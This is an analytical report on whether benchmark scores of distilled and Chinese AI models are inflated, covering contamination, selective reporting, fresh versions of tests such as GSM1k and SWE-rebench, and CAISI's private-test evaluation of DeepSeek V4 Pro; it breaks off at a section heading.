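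*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities at each step. Developers use this method to merge several specialist models into one. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning on three collections of maths problems. On harder competition problems, these specialists scored on average 11.4 points below the model they started from. Students distilled from the specialists reached 97% of their teachers' scores on familiar kinds of maths but lost 8.6 points on the competition problems, a smaller drop than reinforcement learning had caused.

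A stronger teacher alone did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the teacher, which was better than the student at the competition problems, but the student still finished 3.0 points below its starting score on them. When they replaced a tenth of the school maths problems with more varied ones, the student improved on all five maths tests. Narrow training data seems to have caused most of the loss. A developer that trains on a wide range of tasks should see less inflation than one that concentrates on a few benchmarks.

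Combining skills was harder. One student learned programming from one teacher and working with long documents from another, and it improved on every test of the separate skills. On programming questions about long documents, it still scored 44%, the same as before, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%.

### How much skill carries over

Several other experiments from 2026 are more favourable to distillation. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student trained only on maths rose from 39% to 54% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, and to 57% with an improved method. It carried a skill into another subject and beat its teacher there, a smaller maths specialist that scored 52%. The student's scores on IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions, hardly changed.

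*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) studied distillation in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict ordinary text. It compared each student with an identical model trained on the same data in the same order without a teacher. With the best teachers, distilled students improved by 8.9% at predicting kinds of text that the training data did not cover, such as legal and biomedical documents, and by 4.3% on the kind of text they trained on. This suggests that distillation does not mainly teach narrow familiarity, which should have produced the larger gain on familiar text. However, the method needs the teacher's probabilities, so the results are more relevant to companies that distil their own models or open-weight ones than to companies that collect text from Claude.

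Student size may matter too. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study of whether models can learn to test their own guesses properly, models trained on one reasoning puzzle and then attempted a different one. Qwen3-32B's success rate on the new puzzle rose from 57% to 77%. Three versions of the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 32% to between 34% and 38%, increases too small to distinguish from chance.

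*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) is the easiest study to read as a measurement of inflation. In it, a student model learned to choose the better way forward at decision points in long tasks. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 93% on the questions it trained on, and from 43% to 62% on questions from engineering tasks it had never seen, so a little under half of the gain carried over. The 93% overstates the student's accuracy on new tasks by about 30 points, but the gain was not all memorisation.

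Distillation can also make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compares how often small models solve maths problems at the first attempt with how often they solve them at least once in many attempts. Distillation raised every student's average first-attempt score, but no first-attempt score exceeded the starting model's many-attempt score on the same benchmark. The improvement is useful because a user gets one answer, but the results suggest that distillation improved the students' use of their existing ability more than it added new ability.

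These results don't give a general figure for how much distillation inflates scores, because nearly all the students were far smaller than the Chinese flagships and the carry-over varied widely. It exceeded the gain on familiar tests in Lu and Liu's experiment and was negative in some of Wang and colleagues' runs. The two puzzle results hint that the problem shrinks as models grow, but the losses did not become minor when Wang and colleagues ran a smaller version of their experiment on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

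### Publishing the favourable tests

Selective reporting can hide most of a gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs 20 benchmarks and finds its model five points behind an American rival on average. The gap has a standard deviation of six points across the tests. If the developer publishes only the ten most favourable results, the model will typically look less than half a point behind. Repeating those ten tests would not reveal the selection, because a second laboratory would get the same numbers.

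The effect is larger for more uneven models, because there are more extreme results to choose from. Distillation tends to produce uneven models, so it makes selective reporting more rewarding even where it inflates no individual score. A developer can produce the same bias without looking at the results, by listing benchmarks for the skills it worked on most. Either process could explain Moonshot's list for K3, which has many vision and agentic tests and no cyber tests.

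### What detection methods can show

Researchers have built methods for detecting distillation, but these don't measure whether a model's scores are inflated. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, try to identify the teacher a student model was distilled from. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure the probability the student assigns to each answer. They repeat this with an earlier version of the student from before the suspected distillation. The likely source is the teacher whose answers rose most in probability between the two versions.

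The comparison with an earlier version is essential because, without it, the method often picked a teacher whose answers were simply easy to predict. Using the comparison, Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher for all 19 students in their controlled experiments and for seven publicly available models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. In one test, the signal appeared after the student had seen only 32 examples.

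The method works much less well in the cases that governments argue about. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, accuracy fell to zero. OpenAI and Anthropic show users at most summaries of their models' reasoning, so outsiders often lack the text the method needs. Deciding whether a model was distilled at all is also harder than picking its teacher from a known list. The method made that decision with 83% accuracy when the researchers had calibrated it on the same teachers, and 61% when the teachers were new to it. The method also requires the probabilities that a student assigns to each word. Outsiders can compute these for an open-weight Chinese model but usually not for a closed American one, so a survey would tend to find more distillation on the Chinese side even if both sides did it equally.

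A second method identifies individual questions that were in a model's training data. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi et al., 2025) reports that a distilled model answers these questions with unusual certainty, giving many tokens a probability close to 100%. The method scores how far the first 300 tokens of an answer fall short of that certainty. In the best case, it identified 47% of the training questions while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

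On a benchmark of 200 questions, this method would flag about two if none had leaked. If 20 had leaked, it would flag about nine of those and two others. An auditor could reasonably conclude that something had leaked but could not list the leaked questions, and could not work out how many points they were worth because the model might have answered some of them correctly anyway. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained themselves, with leaked and unleaked questions from the same collection. The error rate could be quite different on a commercial model with an unknown training history.

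Evidence that a model was distilled therefore doesn't show that its scores are inflated. For example, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested, without proof, that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Yet the model performed about as well as leading American models at security work, both in Graphistry's own tests and in separate tests by the security company Semgrep.

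### The White House memo and GLM 5.1

The White House memo of 23 April 2026 described distilled models that fall short of the originals but appear to match them on select benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, wrote the memo, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). It concerned organised campaigns that extract skills from American models through proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions.

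The experiments on narrow training data and the effect of selective reporting make that description plausible. Lebovic disputed it with a test that Chinese developers could hardly have trained for, because it uses security weaknesses that Lebovic's team had found itself and not published, including an account takeover at a major American bank. In each of ten scenarios, a model must find and exploit a weakness with a budget of either five million or 25 million tokens. GLM 5.1, which some people allege Zhipu distilled from Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, also allegedly distilled from it, regularly did better too.

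This is good evidence against contamination and selective reporting for those models at that skill, because the questions were private and Zhipu had no say in which results Lebovic published. It doesn't refute everything in the memo, because ten scenarios are a small sample and Lebovic acknowledged that they don't represent the full range of a model's abilities. A model can beat its teacher at hacking and still be worse at other work. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better than GLM 5.1.

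One model in Lebovic's results, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, does fit the memo well. Qwen 3.5, the generation before, scored well on public benchmarks and very badly on the private scenarios. Four days later, Lebovic (2026) reported in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was weaker than GLM 5.1 when it worked alone, but approached the scenarios differently enough to be useful in combination. The memo's description was therefore right about some Chinese models and wrong about others within a single spring. Applying one inflation discount to every Chinese model would have understated GLM 5.1's hacking ability because of a weakness that Qwen 3.5 had.

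### What each cause predicts

An analyst can often learn more about inflation from a second test than from investigating how a developer trained its model. The new questions may be harder and lower every model's score, so the analyst must compare the trailing model with American models that had the same score on the original test. A larger drop for the trailing model is a sign of inflation. If both drop equally, net inflation is zero.

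Leaked questions help only with those questions or close copies of them, so a model that relied on them should score lower on a fresh version of the same test. A model that practised on the test's type of task should do about as well on the fresh version but score lower on other types of task. Some cases fall between the two. Yang and colleagues found a practice problem and a test problem in GSM-8K, both about family members' ages, that differed only in the names and numbers. A model that has learned this pattern will do well on a fresh test if the test reuses it and badly otherwise.

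Shallow imitation, as in the ChatGPT experiment, should show up on long, unfamiliar work, where a model has to notice and recover from its own mistakes. Consistent with this, UK AISI found that open-weight models trailed by more on long simulated cyber attacks than on narrow cyber tasks. It treats the comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated attacks, and it could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. A weaker model with no inflation might stall in the same way.

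A model whose developer reported results selectively should keep its scores on fresh versions of the published tests but rank lower on benchmarks that someone else chose in advance. Several causes can affect one model at once, in which case a broad drop in its results would fit more than one row of the table.

| Cause | Where the model should hold up | Where it should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data, exact or reworded | The original test | A fresh version of the same test |
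| A teacher that passed on test answers | The original test | A fresh version of the same test |
| Training on the test's type of task | A fresh version of the same test | New types of task |
| Shallow imitation of a teacher | Short, familiar tasks and quick human comparisons | Long, unfamiliar work |
| Selective reporting | Fresh versions of the published tests | A set of tests fixed in advance |
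| General skill gained from a teacher | All of these | None of these |

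## Checking a model against a fresh version of the same test

A model that has memorised a test should do worse on new questions of the same kind. To check for this, an analyst builds a fresh test from questions that match the old ones in kind and difficulty. The questions must be newer than the training cut-off (the date of the latest material in the training data) of every model in the comparison, or the newest model may have been trained on them. The analyst then runs the model and reference models, such as the American model that the lag estimate pairs with the Chinese one, on both tests with the same prompt, software and number of attempts, and records how far each model's score drops.

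### Why one model's drop proves little

A fresh test may be harder than the known one. SWE-rebench is a coding test to which the cloud company Nebius adds new software tasks every month. Zhipu's GLM-5 solved 42.1% of the January 2026 tasks, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, and 62.8% of the February tasks, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. It scored 72.8% on the much older SWE-bench Verified, in results that Willison published that winter. Its score was therefore 31 points lower on January's tasks and ten points lower on February's. Claude Opus 4.6 also did better in February, rising from 52.9% to 65.3%, so January's tasks were probably harder than February's.

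Comparing two models' drops removes most of this effect. In the formula behind the ECI, the log-odds of a score are a × (C − D), where C is the model's ability, D the test's difficulty and a its slope. Suppose inflation adds an amount I to a model's log-odds on the known test. Then

log-odds on the known test = a × (C − D_known) + I

log-odds on the fresh test = a × (C − D_fresh)

drop = I + a × (D_fresh − D_known)

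The last term is the extra difficulty of the fresh test, which is the same for every model. It cancels when the analyst subtracts the reference model's drop from the trailing model's:

net inflation = (L_known − L_fresh) of the trailing model − (L_known − L_fresh) of the reference model

where L = ln(p/(1 − p)) and p is the score. A positive result means that the trailing model's known score was the more inflated of the two. The formula doesn't show how inflated either score was on its own, but a lag estimate only needs the difference.

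The cancellation assumes that both tests have the same slope. If the fresh test has a steeper slope, it widens the gap between strong and weak models, and the weaker model will look inflated when it isn't. The best reference is therefore a model with nearly the same score on the known test. The calculation is then a comparison of the two models' scores on the fresh test, and a difference in slope can make the measured inflation larger or smaller but can't create it where there is none.

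### New questions for a school maths test

The best-documented fresh test is GSM1k, a 2024 rewrite of GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems. The company Scale AI paid people about $180,000 to write and check the new problems without help from language models (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Each writer saw three GSM-8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the checks. The researchers discarded another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM-8K's, which left 1,205 problems.

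Several tests compared the difficulty and style of GSM1k, the new problem set, with those of GSM-8K, the original. Nineteen people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two early language models, trained on data from before GSM-8K's publication, did about equally well on both sets. If anything, GSM1k was slightly easier, so a model's lower score on it is unlikely to be due to harder problems.

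The table shows some of the results. The last column is the drop in log-odds.

| Model | GSM-8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, built on a Mistral model | 82.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| Phi-3 medium (Microsoft) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 0.34 |
| Yi-6B-Chat (01.AI, China) | 43.7% | 35.7% | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta) | 75.2% | 69.0% | 0.31 |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 56.6% | 50.4% | 0.25 |
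| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 89.5% | 89.0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.03 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral, France) | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 80.2% | 82.4% | −0.14 |

Yi-6B-Chat lost the most points, but Math-Shepherd lost more in log-odds because its scores were nearer the top of the scale. Scores dropped for almost every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and of the smaller models from the French company Mistral. Yi, Google's small Gemma models and Meta's CodeLlama showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. In this test, inflation was associated with smaller models and certain developers, and several of the worst cases were Western.

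The frontier models' scores hardly dropped on the fresh test. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, but Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the answers. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A fresh test can therefore miss contamination in a model that would solve the problems anyway. This doesn't distort a lag estimate, because the model's score is still about right.

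Memorised questions explain only part of the drops. Models that gave GSM-8K's text a higher probability, a sign of having seen it, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score dropped sharply even though the model showed little sign of having seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training, which rewarded correct steps in worked solutions, may have leaked the right chains of reasoning. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, although their published training data contains a few GSM-8K examples.

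The same experiment shows that testing with only one prompt can give the wrong size for the drop, and sometimes the wrong direction. A maths model from DeepSeek scored 18.7% on GSM-8K and 21.7% on GSM1k, an apparent gain. With a differently worded prompt it scored 76.0% and 69.6%, a drop of 0.32 in log-odds. The first prompt's scores probably understated its ability, because the marking program counted an answer as wrong if its format differed from the examples. Phi-3 medium's drop disappeared under the second prompt.

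GSM1k's difficulty checks were unusually thorough, but other researchers have used similar ones. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes a new version of one category of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The researchers compared 20 models on the new questions only after the questions had passed four statistical tests for being indistinguishable from the old ones.

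### Finishing the question from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation more directly in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, and let them continue. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the problems without having seen them in full. For Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

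Qwen recalled only problems from before its training data ended. Given cut-off problems, it completed six of the 30 from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and none from the 2025 contest, which took place after Qwen's release. It also completed none from a set dated May 2025, and answered 2% of those cut-off problems correctly, compared with 1% for Llama.

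This is very strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen2.5's training data, but it doesn't measure inflation, because the model could probably have solved many of the problems without having seen them. Wu and colleagues built a fresh test of computer-generated arithmetic to find out why reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. Random rewards did not help Llama. On the new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped, and they concluded that random rewards had prompted Qwen to retrieve answers it had already memorized. Long arithmetic is a different skill from competition maths, so the gap between the MATH-500 and arithmetic scores would not measure inflation.

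### A new competition every year

Contest organisers write new, carefully checked problems every year, so the analyst doesn't have to. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, runs models on new contests within hours or days of the problems being published. The paper *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, with four attempts per problem in most of them.

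The comparison corrects for differences in difficulty using human contestants' scores. If contestants at a given rank scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should have scored about 60% in 2024. Many models beat this prediction on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20 points. Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B beat it by about 40 points, or 12 of the contest's 30 problems. The excess was much smaller on the Harvard–MIT tournament, which is less famous and so less likely to be in training data. The correction assumes that whatever made one year's test harder for the contestants also made it harder for models.

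A new contest can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found this for eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, though most were easy ones that didn't affect the overall results.

Contests also become too easy quickly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an update on MathArena, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament. MathArena no longer considers either contest useful for distinguishing frontier models. By November 2026, AIME 2026 was also too easy for open-weight models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 99.2% for GLM-5.2 and 97.1% for Inkling, the American open-weight model from Thinking Machines. The two scores differ by less than one problem in 30, but by 1.3 in log-odds. Log-odds exaggerate tiny differences this close to 100%, so the drop formula needs tests on which the models still fail a good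 share of the questions.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Coding tests have the same problem with leaks, and they also have faulty marking. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from 12 public Python projects. A model is given the bug report and the original code, and it succeeds if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for no longer reporting scores on it.

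Software engineers re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a specific function name. Others checked for features unrelated to the reported bug.

The models had also been trained on the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden test required a setting that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it.

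The models in that investigation were all American, but later scores suggest that Chinese models share the problem. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro at 96.4%, GLM-5.3 at 95.4% and Kimi K3 at 93.4%. OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks. Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so if Vals AI used the original set, Opus 5 must have passed at least about 67 of the flawed ones, and K3 at least about 49. A model might guess some of the hidden requirements from a project's conventions, but recall is a likelier explanation for so many passes.

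OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks, but that test also needed repairs. By October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) had reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and removed 89.

### A worked example with disguised code

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a way to remove a test's familiarity while keeping its difficulty fixed. The researchers reworded the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, renamed files and functions throughout each project, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug without changing what they did. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The bug, the correct behaviour and the marking stayed the same.

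Every model tested did worse on the disguised version. The table gives the scores for the three models that took all 500 tasks, with log-odds in brackets.

| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% (0.984) | 66.8% (0.699) | 0.285 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% (−0.217) | 36.2% (−0.567) | 0.350 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% (−0.128) | 35.6% (−0.593) | 0.465 |

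DeepSeek succeeded 72.8% of the time on the original code and 66.8% on the disguised code, so its log-odds of success fell from ln(72.8/27.2) = 0.984 to ln(66.8/33.2) = 0.699, a drop of 0.285. GPT-5.1's log-odds dropped by 0.350, so DeepSeek's net inflation relative to GPT-5.1 is 0.285 − 0.350, or about −0.06. Relative to GPT-5.4 mini, it is −0.18. Both results are negative, so on this test the Chinese model's score was, if anything, less inflated than the American models' scores.

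Neither result is distinguishable from zero. The standard error of a log-odds is roughly the square root of 1/(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of tasks and p is the fraction solved. Adding the squared errors of the four scores in each comparison and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.19. That is somewhat too large, because the same 500 tasks appear on both sides, but net inflation would still have to be a few tenths of a log-odds unit to be detectable with this many tasks.

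The two OpenAI models are also not well-matched references, because DeepSeek scored 26 to 28 points higher than they did on the original code. DeepSeek kept up its score by taking 100 steps per task instead of 46 and reading more than three times as much text, so a user with a tight budget might have seen a larger drop.

The drops could also have come from confusing names rather than the loss of memorized answers. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 newer tasks from SWE-rebench, written after GPT-5.4 mini's release. The model's score stayed at 17.3%, or 19 tasks solved in each version, which suggests the disguise itself does little harm. But 19 is a small number, and they didn't run this check on the other models.

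### Coding tasks collected every month

The disguised tasks are still old. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that collects new ones from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. Nebius runs every model five times with the same simple agent software and prompts, and marks any result that includes a task older than the model's release. The dataset had grown to 860 tasks by the time Harbor, a site for running such tests, listed it. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a similar, continually updated test that covers a wider range of software projects.

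SWE-rebench makes it possible to compare Chinese and American models with nearly equal scores on SWE-bench Verified. Willison published the Verified scores below, and the fresh scores come from the January and February 2026 rounds of SWE-rebench.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 52.9% | 65.3% |
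| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 47.1% | 60.0% |

Two Chinese models from the same winter gave quite different results. MiniMax M2.5 matched Opus 4.6 on the known test but trailed it by more than ten points on the fresh tests in both January and February, for a net inflation of 0.55 and 0.46. GLM-5's net inflation against Sonnet 4.5 was 0.20 in January and −0.12 in February, so there is no consistent sign that its known score was more inflated than Sonnet 4.5's.

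The samples are small, and the comparison breaks the rule about identical settings, because the two tests use different agent software and the models may have run at different levels of reasoning effort. SWE-rebench's organisers found that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly twice as many tasks in its high-effort mode. GLM-5's January score has a standard error of about seven points from having just 48 tasks. Wizwand lists 1.2 points, but this appears to cover only the variation between repeated runs. Opus 4.6's three-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-rebench amounts to fewer than two of 57 tasks, but AI Productivity, a website that reviews AI tools, saw a sign of contamination in it because the lead on SWE-bench Verified was only 0.2 points.

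There is less evidence for the newest Chinese models. In August 2026, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, published scores on 63 of its own coding tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 58, and Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 solved 57 each. K3 was slightly behind Fable 5 in Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified results, so this comparison doesn't suggest that K3's score there was more inflated than Fable 5's. GLM-5.3 solved 79% of the Rails tasks, against 83% for xAI's Grok 4.6 and 84% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, after scoring within a point of both on SWE-bench Verified. Those gaps are only two or three tasks. The Rails tasks are also not strictly a fresh version of SWE-bench, because they involve a different programming language and a project at least as well known as any in the original.

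### What a fresh test cannot catch

A fresh test can show that a model memorised questions, but not that it practised heavily on that type of question. SWE-rebench tasks have the same form as SWE-bench tasks, and *SWE-bench Goes Live!* mentions several systems that generate thousands of such tasks for training. A model trained this way will also do well on next month's tasks, so its net inflation will be near zero even if it is much weaker at other kinds of programming. A result of zero therefore rules out a net advantage from leaked questions, but does not show whether the trailing model is as good as the reference model at anything else.

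Comparing scores across task types gives some idea of how much this check misses. MathArena now includes contests that require written proofs, which are harder to train on because a computer cannot mark them as easily as a final number. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the best open model on the platform, trailed GPT-5.5 by 16 points on final-answer contests (76% against 92%) and by 38 points on the proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (61% against 98%). On a test that asks models to prove false statements, where the right response is to refuse or admit failure, V4 Pro scored 14% and GPT-5.5 scored 72%.

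That is the pattern to expect if V4 Pro had been trained mainly on problems with checkable answers, but it depends on which model V4 Pro is compared with. Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar final-answer score (78%) but did worse than V4 Pro on the proofs (47%) and the false statements (4.5%). GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at proofs. The Olympiad also has only six problems, and MathArena's organisers warn against using sets that small to rank models.

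The American open-weight models are also a useful comparison because they are closer to the Chinese models in size and purpose. GLM-5.2 and Inkling had nearly equal scores on AIME 2026, both close to full marks. If GLM-5.2's score came from contest practice, it should have done worse than Inkling on other kinds of work. But on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives GLM-5.2 20.9%, Inkling 5.4% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 3.1%.

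## Checking a model on private tests

A private test is safe from contamination as long as its questions stay secret, because developers cannot train a model on them. If its tasks take a form that developers have not practised, it can also reveal heavy practice, which a fresh version of a known test misses. But a private test rarely matches any public one in kind and difficulty, so a low score may only mean that the model lacks a skill the test requires.

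CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has run the best-known checks of Chinese models on private tests. In 2026 it twice estimated that a Chinese flagship model was several months further behind US models than the developer's own results suggested. Most of the tests it used were public, though, and the private ones account for only part of the difference.

### How CAISI turns scores into one number

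CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were not public. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote, the model must make a working copy of a command-line tool (a program run by typing commands) in a different programming language, and hidden tests check how the copy behaves. In ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, the model must work out a puzzle's rule from a few examples. CAISI used the "semi-private" set, which the foundation does not publish but a few outside parties may have seen.

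To combine the results, CAISI uses the one-parameter form of item response theory, known as 1PL:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. Unlike the formula behind Epoch's index, this one predicts success on single tasks and has no slope. It assumes that extra ability raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well.

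If all models attempt the same equally weighted tasks, a model's estimated ability depends only on how many it solves, not on which ones. Statisticians like the 1PL model partly for this property, but it also hides unevenness. A model that is excellent at maths and poor at hacking can get the same estimate as one that is middling at both. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, lists among the caveats that a test may measure several abilities at once (multidimensionality).

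CAISI scales its ability scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds on any given task. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, this scale implies a 93% chance for GPT-5.5 and a 76% chance for Opus 4.6, which scored 999.

The calculation weights the five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in V4 Pro's results, so it carried a fifth of the weight, as much as three maths tests with 143 problems in all. PortBench shared the software field with SWE-bench Verified, so it carried about a tenth. The two private tests made up roughly 30% of the total weight.

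### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

DeepSeek's published scores put V4 Pro level with two-month-old American models such as Opus 4.6, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. Random error explains very little of that difference. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points either way. The American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. The margin doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks, which matters far more.

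The table gives CAISI's results for V4 Pro and two American models.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
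| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek's claim holds up on five of these nine tests. In science and maths, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 or came within a point of it on CAISI's own machines. The model was well behind on hacking, PortBench and the puzzles, none of which were in DeepSeek's report, and somewhat behind on SWE-bench Verified. A good part of the difference between the two-month and eight-month lag estimates therefore comes from which skills each side tested.

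V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more on the public hacking test (1.65 in log-odds) than on PortBench (1.51) or ARC-AGI-2 (1.49), so test secrecy does not explain its weak results. CAISI built the hacking test from 285 hard challenges on a training platform run by Arizona State University, but it ran V4 Pro on only some of them and estimated its results on the rest with its statistical model.

The maths tests have a different problem. They are too easy, and all three models scored between 92% and 100%. In a 1PL model, the information a task provides is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the test-taker's chance of solving it, so a task is most informative when that chance is even. A problem that a model solves 96% of the time carries less than a sixth of the information of one it solves half the time. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 tied on PUMaC, which pulls their estimated abilities together slightly.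 If the maths tests distort CAISI's result, they probably make the estimated lag a little too short. Easy tests on a developer's own list also make a model look level with its rivals.

That leaves contamination, which the May results can hardly measure. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so DeepSeek did not exaggerate it, but a model that had seen the questions would score just as well in CAISI's run. To find out how many of the six months come from leaked questions, someone would have to run V4 Pro and the American models on fresh versions of the benchmarks on DeepSeek's list. The closest comparison among CAISI's tests is between SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, and PortBench, a private one.

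CAISI's chart of the disagreement could also mislead someone who skims it. One half shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, and the other shows benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". Selecting benchmarks this way would make any mixed set of results look bad. CAISI calculated the eight-month figure from its whole suite, including the tests on which V4 Pro did well, so that figure does not have this flaw.

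### What the ARC-AGI-2 result adds

V4 Pro solved 46% of the semi-private puzzles, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek could not easily have trained on these puzzles, though developers can still practise on others of the same type that the foundation publishes. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by more points here than on any other benchmark in the table.

The result fits CNAS's observation that Chinese models lag less on software than on abstract puzzles. That difference does not necessarily mean that their software scores are inflated. Testing a small American model would have helped show whether cheaper models in general struggle with the puzzles. CAISI tried to test GPT-5.4 mini, but had no result to report because of technical problems. CAISI's percentages are not comparable with those on the ARC Prize Foundation's leaderboard, because CAISI averages over tasks and the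 foundation uses a different formula.

### GLM-5.2 and the choice of reference model

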